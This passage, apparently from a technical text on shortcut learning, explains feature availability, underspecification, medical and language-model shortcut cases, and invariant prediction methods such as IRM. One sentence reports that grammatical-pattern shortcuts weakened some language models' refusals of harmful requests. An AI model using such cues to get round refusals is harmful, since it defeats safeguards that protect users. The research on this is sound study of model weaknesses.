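A different explanation concerns how hard features are to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* distinguishes a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the training labels) from its *availability* (how easily a model can extract it from the input). A metal token in a fixed corner of an X-ray is much more available than a faint opacity that could be anywhere in either lung.

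Availability matters because a network learns little from examples that it already gets right by a wide margin. Under the logistic loss, an example's contribution to the weight update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^s), where s is the example's score. This factor is 50% at a score of 0 and less than 2% at a score of 4. If the network learns the token first and this brings most examples to high scores, little error is left to teach it about opacity. Unlike the two skews, this account usually assumes that the cue is simpler than the stable feature. When the stable feature is simpler, the same tendency helps the developer.

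Sometimes the data do not favour either feature. *Underspecification* means that many rules fit the training data equally well but differ on other inputs. Bell and Wang point out that infinitely many functions fit any given training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one the training method finds. Even with only five yes-or-no features, the number of such rules can be large. If all five features agree with the label in every training example, the data cover only 2 of the 32 possible combinations, and a rule can give either answer on each of the other 30. About a billion rules (2³⁰) therefore have no training error.

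In underspecification, several models are equally accurate on the data, so something other than accuracy determines which one training produces, such as the availability of features, the design of the network or the random starting weights. In hospital 1, by contrast, models that use the mark fit the data clearly better.

### Experiments on which feature wins

Recent experiments with language models directly tested which cue a model learns when two fit the training data equally well. A researcher trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, to separate computer code with Spanish wording from English prose. The model could separate the training examples perfectly either by language or by whether the text was code. When given the combinations missing from training, Spanish prose and English code, it classified them by language.

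The researcher repeated this with 37 features, including capital letters, emotional tone and whether a passage contained a lie, which gave 663 usable pairs. The researcher then assigned each feature a number, its *feature strength*, so that the difference between two strengths predicts how firmly the model follows one feature over the other. Strengths calculated from all the pairs but one predicted which feature the model followed in the remaining pair 92.4% of the time. Language was among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and flattery of the user were among the weakest, which matters for classifiers meant to detect them. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the trained model towards it.

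However, a feature's strength depends on the classifier and on how the features are paired, not only on the text. The ranking of features was different for a simpler classifier that used the model's internal activations as input (the rank correlation was 0.63). The model learned mood when it was trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when it was trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones. When two features were almost equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned, and about 40% of the runs ended with a model that gave nearly every passage the same label.

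The main results come from one small model and from passages that other language models wrote and labelled. An AI system did most of the work. The researcher thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right.

### Generative classifiers

If shortcuts arise because a network stops learning once an easy cue predicts the labels well, a training objective that keeps it learning might prevent them. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this idea in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. An ordinary, or *discriminative*, classifier learns P(Y | X) directly. A *generative* classifier learns P(X | Y), what the inputs of each class look like, and then picks the class y with the highest P(x | y) · P(y). It cannot learn only the background, because it has to model the whole picture.

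They compared the two on five benchmarks. For Waterbirds (water birds or land birds), CelebA (blond hair or not) and CivilComments (toxic comments or not), the "after shift" score is accuracy in the group where accuracy is lowest, such as blond men in CelebA. For Camelyon (tissue slides), it is accuracy on slides from a new hospital. For FMoW (satellite images), it is accuracy on later images from the region where accuracy is lowest.

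| Benchmark | ERM, same distribution | Generative, same distribution | ERM, after shift | Generative, after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better after every shift, but on CelebA they led a discriminative method that rebalances the classes by only half a point; that method reached 68.9%. On CivilComments, their gain for the worst group came with a loss of almost 11 points overall. Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch to keep the comparison fair, so the results do not show how large the advantage would be over discriminative models that start from extensive pretraining.

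Further tests support the proposed mechanism. On CivilComments, the training signal from majority examples quickly vanished in the discriminative model but not in the generative one. Training a discriminative model to predict the text as well as the label did not improve its worst-group accuracy, which was 35.4% with the extra task and 35.7% without it. Larger discriminative image models did no better on Waterbirds either.

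In a simulation by Li and colleagues, the generative method's advantage depended on how noisy the stable feature was. The data initially had a stable feature with little noise, a cue that was right 90% of the time and 1,024 irrelevant features. A simple generative method gave the cue almost no weight after 16 examples, while logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, relied on the cue until it had thousands of examples. When the researchers increased the spread of the stable feature from 0.15 to 0.6, the generative method did worse both with and without the shift. They conclude that it favours features that are *consistently* predictive in training.

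The feature most consistently associated with the label in training may not remain reliable when conditions change. The probabilities for hospital 1 came from P(A | Y), P(S | Y) and Bayes' rule, as they would in a generative classifier, and the prediction still followed the mark in every case. Li and colleagues also describe the computation needed to run these classifiers, especially the image models, as impractically high.

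### Would more data from the same source help?

More data removes chance correlations and can sometimes weaken a model's reliance on a real shortcut. In the geometric skew example, adding a single hard cow on sand and its mirror-image camel would change the max-margin rule to w = 2 and v = 0. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, logistic regression also gave the cue less weight as the number of examples grew. In both cases, the stable feature was sufficient by itself, and the larger sample included counterexamples to the cue.

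Without those conditions, a larger sample helps little. With a million more patients from hospital 1, the mark would still be the more accurate cue. More data in the same proportions leave p unchanged, so statistical skew persists. If every piece of code in the source is in Spanish, collecting more of it will never produce a counterexample. A different kind of data did help in the language-model experiments, where adding one of the two missing combinations, labelled by the intended feature, was enough for the model to classify the other correctly in 69% of the pairs.

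## Shortcuts found in medical and language models

Unlike researchers who plant a cue in their training data, developers who train models on hospital records or web text don't know which associations are unstable. Often the first sign of a problem is a drop in accuracy in a new setting. That drop doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because the new patients may be harder to diagnose or the new hospital may define the disease differently. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing only the cue, either in the input to see whether the prediction changes, or in the training data to see whether the model loses more accuracy in new settings.

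Medical studies often report the *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Treatment as a hidden cause

In the best-known case, from the 1990s, researchers trained several models on the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that a neural network had the highest AUC, 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

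Doctors consider asthma a serious complication of pneumonia, so hospitals had often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The researchers decided against using the neural network on patients because it might have learned the same association between asthma and lower risk, and they had no way to see how it made its predictions.

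The researchers found this cue by reading one of the model's rules. Using the cue would have improved the model's score on held-out data, and on data from any other hospital that treated asthma patients the same way. The association had a causal basis, because asthma led to intensive care, which improved survival. But it depended on the hospitals' treatment policy, and a hospital that sent "low-risk" asthma patients home would have changed that policy.

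Zech and colleagues warn of a similar problem with X-rays. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a chest tube, so many of the positive scans in one public collection show a tube. A model might learn to detect the tube, and could then do well at many hospitals but still miss the condition in emergency patients who have not yet been treated.

### Recognising the hospital

The pneumonia detectors that Zech and colleagues trained in 2018 provide more direct evidence of a shortcut. The scans came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

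| Training data | AUC on new scans from the training source | AUC at the other large hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The two detectors trained at a single hospital did significantly worse at the other large hospital, while their smaller losses in Indiana could be due to chance. The detector trained on both hospitals was almost no better at distinguishing sick from healthy patients within a hospital, with an AUC of 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH scans alone, although its overall score was far higher than that of either single-hospital detector.

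The high pooled score came largely from comparisons between hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data, and NIH supplied 80% of the other scans. A rule that ignores the images and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUC of 0.861.

A network trained to identify which hospital a scan came from was right for more than 99.9% of the scans from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right helped the network do this. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH scan were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the tokens would leave many other clues. Another network separated Mount Sinai's ward scans from its emergency scans without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency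 scans with inverted colours. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand.

To test whether a pneumonia detector uses the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new scans from both | AUC in Indiana |
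|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The detector trained on sources with equal pneumonia rates did about as well on scans from Indiana as on new scans from those sources. When the rates differed more, the detector's score on its own sources rose, and a gap appeared between that score and the Indiana score. The hospital is a common cause here of the scan's appearance and the pneumonia label.

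The evidence is stronger for the inflated internal scores than for the lower scores in Indiana, where only 39 scans showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest Indiana score (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the interval for the balanced detector (0.645 to 0.819). In the original comparison, the detector trained on both hospitals also had the highest Indiana score of the three, even though it had the most opportunity to use the hospital as a shortcut.

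Other differences between the hospitals could also explain the losses between NIH and Mount Sinai. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than NIH's, and most of its scans were portable scans of inpatients. Its labels were also looser, because the program that processed the radiologists' reports counted a scan as positive when the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. But looser labels at one hospital probably don't explain the results of the five-set experiment, because the internal score rose whichever hospital had more pneumonia.

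### Positive and negative scans from different places

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took positive scans from one collection and negative scans from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this practice by combining 408 positive scans from journal figures and websites with 112,120 negative scans from NIH. Selecting scans this way was enough by itself to make a scan's source a perfect predictor of the disease.

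The detectors did very well on held-out scans but lost half their predictive performance on a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer unstable cues, because the positive and negative scans came from the same region. But detectors trained on the Spanish data also did well on held-out scans from that dataset and poorly on the first dataset.

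They then swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative scan. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative scan and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these changed the odds as much for the positive scan, and only about four did for the negative one. Moving the shoulders in a negative scan to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in positive scans, multiplied the odds by about 700.

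A left–right marker has no effect on whether the patient is infected, so these edits show that the detectors used it, but not how much of the overall loss it caused. DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the loss. Simpler models had the same problem, and the gap persisted when a Spanish scan counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so a difference in labelling is a less likely cause. Journals may still have printed unusually clear cases, which relabelling would not fully correct for.

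An external test can miss a shortcut that works in both the training data and the external data. In both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. If men made up more of the positive cases in both, a detector that relied on sex would keep some of its accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, but they did not measure how much of the half that remained in external testing came from such shortcuts.

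### A drop without a known cue

Many external validations report a drop in performance without identifying a cue that explains it. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. These results gave hospitals good reason to distrust the model, but they are not evidence that it relied on a particular shortcut.

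Accuracy can also drop within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 detector had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set extended almost a year beyond the first, so the patients and the disease may both have changed.

*CardioMeta* (2026) has the same ambiguity. It trained a model for diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease on NHANES, an American health survey, then applied it to MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records, where performance fell sharply. The hospital patients were older and sicker, and their diagnoses came from clinical documentation instead of the survey's standardised measurements. Limited further training on the hospital data recovered much of the loss, which suggests that some of what the model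 had learned still applied.

Testing a model on the same patients but changing what counts as a positive case can narrow down the explanation. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* does this with patients from a hospital in Leeds, using a version of the test that also counts other kinds of pneumonia as positive. If a supposed COVID-19 detector scores better on that version, it has probably learned to detect pneumonia in general.

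### Heart-disease models in two hospital systems

*Unlocking AI outside the training distribution* (Puli, 2024) separates the performance lost by moving a model to a new hospital system from the difficulty of making predictions for the patients there. The study covers two New York hospital systems, Columbia and NYU Langone, each with more than a million patients. It scores models by *concordance*, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model correctly predicts who will develop the disease sooner. Models that predicted heart attacks from the same kinds of records scored as follows.

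| Training hospital | Concordance at Columbia | Concordance at NYU |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| NYU | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Researchers usually compare a model's performance at its own hospital with its performance at the other. By that measure, the Columbia model lost 0.05 and the NYU model lost nothing. Puli instead compares the other hospital's model with the local one on the same patients, much as Blaas and colleagues do, and calls the difference the *T-gap*. The Columbia model was 0.03 worse than the local model at NYU, and the NYU model was 0.02 worse than the local model at Columbia.

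The NYU model therefore had a small transfer loss, which was hidden because Columbia's patients were easier to rank. About 0.02 of the Columbia model's 0.05 drop occurred because NYU's patients were harder to rank. In another of Puli's comparisons, a model's concordance differed by 0.11 between the hospitals, but its T-gap was only 0.02. Concordance also differed by as much as 0.20 between subgroups of patients, mostly because some groups were harder to predict even for a locally trained model.

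These models used hundreds of features from ordinary records, including up to 669 diagnosis codes, with little selection by experts. They still outperformed PREVENT, a recent risk score built on a few established risk factors. PREVENT scored 0.81 at Columbia and 0.79 at NYU. Relying on many associations did not ruin transfer here.

Adding laboratory results and vital signs lowered concordance at the other hospital for most models. Puli suspects that the hospitals differ in which patients get which tests, so that a missing result means different things at each hospital. That would make missing results a plausible shortcut, but the study does not test this explanation.

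The transfer results are probably somewhat optimistic. Puli chose the combination of features that did best at the other hospital, so that hospital had already played a part in development. Both hospital systems are in the same city and may share patients and habits of care. The records also contain a version of the asthma problem. Doctors may have treated patients whom older scores marked as high-risk, delaying their heart disease and making similar patients look safer than they would be without treatment.

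### Grammar as a cue

Language models can associate the grammatical form of a question with its subject. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), a model correctly answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" but gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string with the same parts of speech in the same order.

To test whether training could produce this behaviour, they made 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact, such as a city's country or a book's author, had its own grammatical pattern. They trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on these examples, then tested the models on facts phrased in their usual pattern or in a pattern from another subject. The table gives the accuracy of the largest instruction-tuned model.

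| Wording of the test prompt | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same classes | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference, but using another subject's pattern more than halved accuracy on the training wording. If the model had simply memorised the pair "Paris, France", it would have scored high in both columns. The smaller models also lost 41 to 51 percentage points on the training wording, so using a larger model did not prevent the drop. The association came from how Shaib and colleagues built the data, so the results clearly show that a language model can learn such a shortcut.

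Grammar alone may not have been the cue. With random words in the same grammatical slots, the trained model reached only 13% accuracy in the usual pattern, so it also needed a fairly normal sentence.

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in existing models. They tested whether each model could classify tweets as positive or negative, using synonyms in patterns that counted as familiar or unfamiliar to that model. With the unfamiliar patterns, accuracy fell from 85% to 48% for OLMo-2-7B, from 100% to 44% for GPT-4o-mini and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o. It stayed at 33% for Llama 4 Maverick.

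These figures are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. Shaib and colleagues classed a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if the model had answered wrongly. A model that finds a wording difficult for any reason will tend to fail again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, so part of the drop comes from the method itself. Shaib and colleagues also call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm that those models had trained on the relevant data. They did not test reasoning models, and newer models have since superseded both models.

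The same association between grammar and subject also weakened some models' refusals of harmful requests.

### Confident false answers

A language model may also answer a question about a particular person by giving the answer typical of similar people. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied this with 20,000 invented people, each with a birth city, an employer and four other attributes. They set the strength of the link between surnames and attributes with ρ, the probability that a person had the attribute assigned to their surname rather than a random one. In real text, this kind of link often has a common cause, such as a family's region of origin, which influences both its surname and where its members are born.

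The experiment shows why confidence is a poor guide to such errors. If ρ is 0.9, a guess based on the surname is right for about nine strangers in ten, so high confidence can be statistically justified even when the model has no other information about the person. A filter that blocks uncertain answers will let these guesses through, including the one in ten that is wrong, even without a distribution shift.

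Wang and colleagues found that methods for detecting false answers became much less reliable as ρ increased, whether the methods used the model's output probabilities or its internal activations. They also trained models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. With stronger surname associations, the models refused less often and were less accurate about people they had seen in training. Enlarging the models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not solve either problem.

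Researchers tested existing models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and measured how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave more confident and more consistent answers when this overlap was high, even when the answers were wrong. For two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, most methods for detecting wrong answers did barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap.

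The second part of the study is observational. Wikipedia overlap is only a stand-in for the associations in a model's training text, and questions with high overlap may differ from the others in topic or difficulty. The surname experiment avoids this problem because Wang and colleagues set the association themselves. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 have successors, so these results do not show how often current models make such errors.

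### Planted cues that did little harm

A cue in the training data does not always become a shortcut. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues added irrelevant patterns to 10% or 90% of the examples used to refine Meta's older Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models. In one set, only the good answers contained an unnecessary date. In another, every correct answer to an arithmetic problem was between 1 and 5.

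The study compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good answers, while DPO and KTO also use examples of bad answers. The comparison covered three model sizes and nine planted patterns, with 162 trained models in total.

More contamination often reduced accuracy. The largest losses came when every good answer to a question about a document was "no answer". But on arithmetic, accuracy often stayed about the same or rose slightly when contamination increased from 10% to 90%.

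No training method was best on every task. DPO and KTO scored higher on arithmetic, while supervised fine-tuning scored higher on most of the document tasks, at roughly 40% to 48% against 30% to 34%. Shuieh and colleagues also report that supervised fine-tuning's scores on the document tasks fell more sharply as contamination increased. A method can therefore be more accurate at both levels of contamination and still be more sensitive to the cue. All the models had been extensively trained before they were exposed to these patterns, and they may already have been good enough at arithmetic that using an irrelevant word helped them little.

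## Predictors that hold across settings

Developers can crop a watermark out of an X-ray only if they have noticed it. A more general remedy is to build an *invariant predictor*, which uses only features whose relation to the target stays the same in every domain considered. The argument for using causes as those features relies on a theorem about worst-case error.

### The worst-case guarantee

Suppose interventions can change every variable except the target Y in any way, Y's own mechanism stays the same, and the features include all of Y's direct causes. Then no predictor has a lower worst-case error than the best one that uses only those causes. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove a general version of this for squared error in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*.

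1. Because Y's mechanism stays the same, P(Y | direct causes) is the same in every domain. The causal predictor outputs the average value of Y given those causes.
2. Take any domain, and any rival rule that also uses other features. In a scrambled copy of the domain, the causes and Y have the same joint distribution as before, but the other features are random noise. The copy is a possible domain because interventions can change those features in any way.
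3. In the scrambled copy, the other features contain no information about Y, so the rival's error is at least as high as the causal predictor's.
4. The causal predictor ignores those features, so its error is the same in the copy as in the original.
5. So however badly the causal predictor does in its worst domain, the rival does at least as badly somewhere.

The theorem compares worst cases only. In a particular domain, including the one that supplied the training data, the rival may do much better.

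### A linear example

Let X1 and e be independent, each with variance 1, and let Y = X1 + e. Let X2 = Y + u, where u is independent noise with variance 0.25. For example, Y could be the severity of a disease, X1 exposure to its cause, and X2 a blood test that measures severity with some error.

Once X1 is known, the only unknown part of Y is e, and X2 − X1 = e + u is a noisy reading of it. The best linear guess at e is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 times that reading, so least squares, the linear form of ERM, gives

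X1 + 0.8(X2 − X1) = 0.2 X1 + 0.8 X2.

Its mean squared error is 0.20, compared with 1 for X1 alone. The causal predictor is therefore five times worse in the training domain.

Suppose a laboratory recalibrates the blood test so that every reading rises by c. The error of the least-squares rule becomes 0.20 + 0.64c², while the causal predictor's error stays at 1. The causal predictor has the lower error only when c exceeds about 1.12, or three quarters of the standard deviation of X2.

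In the scrambled copy from the proof, X2 is noise with the same variance as before, 2.25, and the least-squares predictor has an error of 3.08. This error grows without limit as the interventions on X2 get larger, so if they can be arbitrarily large, only a weight of zero on X2 keeps the error bounded.

### What fails when a premise fails

When the target's own mechanism changes, an effect of the target can be a better feature than a cause. Suppose a new treatment lowers Y by 2 for everybody, which changes the mechanism of Y. The causal predictor gives the same predictions as before, so its error rises from 1 to 5. The least-squares predictor uses the blood test, whose result shifts with Y, so its error rises only from 0.20 to 0.36.

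The argument also fails when a hidden variable H affects both X1 and Y. Suppose X1 = H + n and Y = X1 + H + e, where H, n and e are independent with variance 1. Regressing Y on X1 gives a slope of 1.5 and an error of 1.5. The causal slope is 1, and predicting with it gives an error of 2. If an experimenter then assigns X1 at random with the same variance, the regression's error rises to 2.5, while the error from using the causal slope stays at 2.

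Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) prove in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that the causal function has the lowest worst-case error if at least one possible intervention cuts the link between the features and the hidden cause in this way. If every possible intervention preserves the link, another function may be better. For example, if the intervention adds a constant c to X1, the regression has lower error than the causal function until c exceeds about 1.41. The causal slope is also harder to find here, because regression on the observed causes no longer gives it. The analyst needs something extra, such as an instrument, which is a variable that moves X1 but affects Y only through X1.

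Even a stable mechanism helps only where it can be learned from the training data. When exposure in the new domain falls outside the training range, the model is underspecified again. Christiansen and colleagues show that generalising then requires strong assumptions about the function's shape, such as that it continues as a straight line.

The theorem still holds when shifts are mild, but it may not be relevant. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare average errors, using a feature equal to γY plus noise, where γ varies across domains. If γ averages zero, the invariant predictor, which ignores this feature, does at least as well on average as a predictor that uses it and is trained on the pooled data. If γ's average is not zero, they can prove that the invariant predictor has an advantage only when γ varies enough. On School, a real dataset, their method did no better or worse than pooling,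 and they suspect that the domains differed too little.

Often none of the features causes Y. In the invented hospitals, a predictor restricted to causes would ignore the X-ray and be right half the time. The proof requires only that P(Y | chosen features) stays the same, so the theorem supports using stable features in general. Opacity is stable as long as the prevalence of pneumonia and the way lungs react to it do not change. Direct causes are special because they are stable under a single assumption, that nothing has altered the mechanism of Y.

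Using all the stable information is not always best. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) considers stable relations of the form P(Y | stable features, do(other features)). The full set of stable features is optimal in the worst case if that expression reduces to an ordinary conditional probability. Otherwise, a smaller set may do better.

### Testing subsets of features

Few developers know what causes the outcome they want to predict. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) reverse the theorem's logic. If direct causes give stable predictions, then stability across domains is evidence about which features are direct causes. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, has three steps.

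1. For each subset of the features, predict Y from that subset, using data from all the training domains.
2. Test whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in every domain, and reject the subset if they do not.
3. Report the features that appear in every subset that passes.

If the test wrongly rejects the true set of direct causes at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability every reported feature is a direct cause. The method may still miss some direct causes. We can compare two choices for a second training domain in the linear example. In the first, X2 is higher by 2. In the second, X2 is higher by 2 and X1 has a variance of 4.

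| Features used | Only X2 shifts | X2 shifts and X1 varies more |
|---|---|---|
| None | passes | fails |
| X1 | passes | passes |
| X2 | fails | fails |
| X1 and X2 | fails | fails |
| Reported as causes | none | X1 |

When only X2 shifts, Y has the same distribution in both domains, so the subset with no features also passes. Invariant causal prediction therefore returns no features, which is a reasonable way to avoid false claims about causes but gives poor predictions. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues instead choose the passing subset with the lowest error on held-out data. If all the training domains are identical, their method uses every feature, while invariant causal prediction still returns none. Testing every subset takes 1,024 tests for 10 features and over a billion for 30, so they also offer a faster search that modifies one subset to get the next.

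They tested the method on gene activity, predicting one gene's activity from that of ten others chosen for their predictive value. The training data contained 160 ordinary measurements and up to 1,478 from experiments in which researchers had deleted a gene. Each test used one deletion held back from training. Pooling the data worked well in 39 problems where the deleted gene was a cause of the target gene. In 269 problems where it was not, pooling led to more severe errors than using the invariant subsets did. These 269 were picked because the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target, which makes them especially hard for pooling. The automatic method performed about as well as a version that was told which gene to exclude.

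A subset of predictors that passes in training can still fail later if it omits a cause, as Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) show in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*. Suppose that Y = X1 + X3 + e and that X3 has the same distribution in every training domain. Then X1 passes by itself. If X3 rises by 3 in a new domain, predictions from X1 are too low by 3 on average. No test on the training data can rule this out. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume stability in the new domain, and they doubt that anyone could prove a useful result without an assumption of this kind.

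*Causal Transfer Learning*, by Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, replaces that assumption with others and uses data from the new domain in which everything but the target is recorded. In its example, which concerns blood cells in mice, one cell measurement, A, affects the target Y, which affects another measurement, Z. The new domain consists of mice with a gene knocked out, and the knockout changes both A and Z. Ordinary feature selection may select Z because it predicts Y more precisely than A does in the training data, but P(Y | Z) and P(Y | A, Z) change after the knockout, while P(Y | A) does not.

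Magliacane and colleagues' method searches for a set of features that blocks all dependence between the knockout and Y. Y is missing in the new domain, so no one can check directly whether a set does this. The method instead infers it from a causal graph, or the parts of one that the data determine, using the effects of other interventions in the training data. It then picks the qualifying set with the lowest training error. The method assumes that the knockout does not act directly on Y and that the new domain creates no dependences absent from training. Magliacane and colleagues concede that the data cannot confirm these assumptions.

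### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing subsets makes little sense for photographs, because a single pixel is neither stable nor unstable. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, therefore learns its own features. A function Φ turns the input into a representation, and a simple final rule w turns the representation into a prediction. Writing R_e for the average error in training domain e, the objective is to

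minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising R_e(w∘Φ) in every training domain e.

The constraint requires the same final rule, w, to be the best one in every training domain. If Φ includes the background of cow photographs, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from another, the best weight on the background differs between the countries, so no single w satisfies the constraint until Φ drops the background.

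Solving this exactly is difficult, because each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise Σ_e { R_e(Φ) + λ · [slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1]² }.

Here Φ produces the prediction itself and w rescales it. If the slope is not zero, a slight rescaling would reduce the error in domain e, so the predictor is not optimal there. The constant λ sets how much invariance matters relative to accuracy. In the linear example, the slope for the causal predictor is zero no matter how X2 shifts. For the least-squares rule, the slope is zero in the original domain and 1.28c² in the shifted one, or 5.12 when c = 2.

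IRM also allows the noise in Y to differ between settings, which invariant causal prediction does not. If Y is noisier in one hospital than another, even the true causes give errors with different distributions, and the subset test rejects them. IRM requires only that the best prediction for a given representation be the same in each hospital. In simulations with three training domains, Arjovsky and colleagues found that IRM estimated the weights on causal and non-causal features more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction.

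The best-known test in "Invariant Risk Minimization" is Colored MNIST, in which a model sorts handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The test flips a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape agrees with its label only 75% of the time. It also colours each digit red or green so that colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. Shape corresponds to opacity in the invented hospitals, and colour to the scanner mark. A rule based on colour is right 85% of the time on average in training but 10% in the test domain, while a rule based on shape is right 75% of the time in both.

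ERM favours colour on these data, but IRM uses the difference between 80% and 90% to identify colour as unstable. Arjovsky and colleagues offer the experiment as evidence that two training domains can be enough.

### Where the penalty misses an unstable cue

Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a rule could rely on an unstable cue and still escape both parts of the IRMv1 objective. It can, even in a two-feature version of Colored MNIST. Code label, shape and colour as +1 or −1, and let shape agree with the label 90% of the time. The best rule without colour predicts 0.8 × shape, with a squared error of 0.36. Now consider

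0.625 × shape + 0.33 × colour.

The slope for this rule is zero in every domain, however reliable colour is, so adding more domains would not help detect it. Its training error is 0.30 when colour agrees with the label 80% of the time and 0.24 when they agree 90% of the time. IRMv1 therefore ranks it above the invariant rule. When agreement falls to 10%, its error rises to 0.76. In this small example, the sign of the score still follows shape, so the rule distorts the size of the scores but not the yes-or-no answers.

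*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that failures of this kind occur in simple problems modelled on the examples used to motivate IRM, and that IRMv1 can generalise worse than ERM in these cases. It also finds the method very sensitive to random variation in the sample. In experiments for *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), IRM did no better than ERM on another coloured version of MNIST, though a model trained on greyscale images did perfectly.

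A defender of IRM can reply that these faults come from simplifying IRM to IRMv1. The original constraint, with a flexible final rule, would reject the rule above, because the probability of the label given a particular score changes with the reliability of colour. Arjovsky and colleagues say that stricter checks should exclude more of the unstable predictors, but they leave designing such checks to later work.

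### How many training domains, and how different

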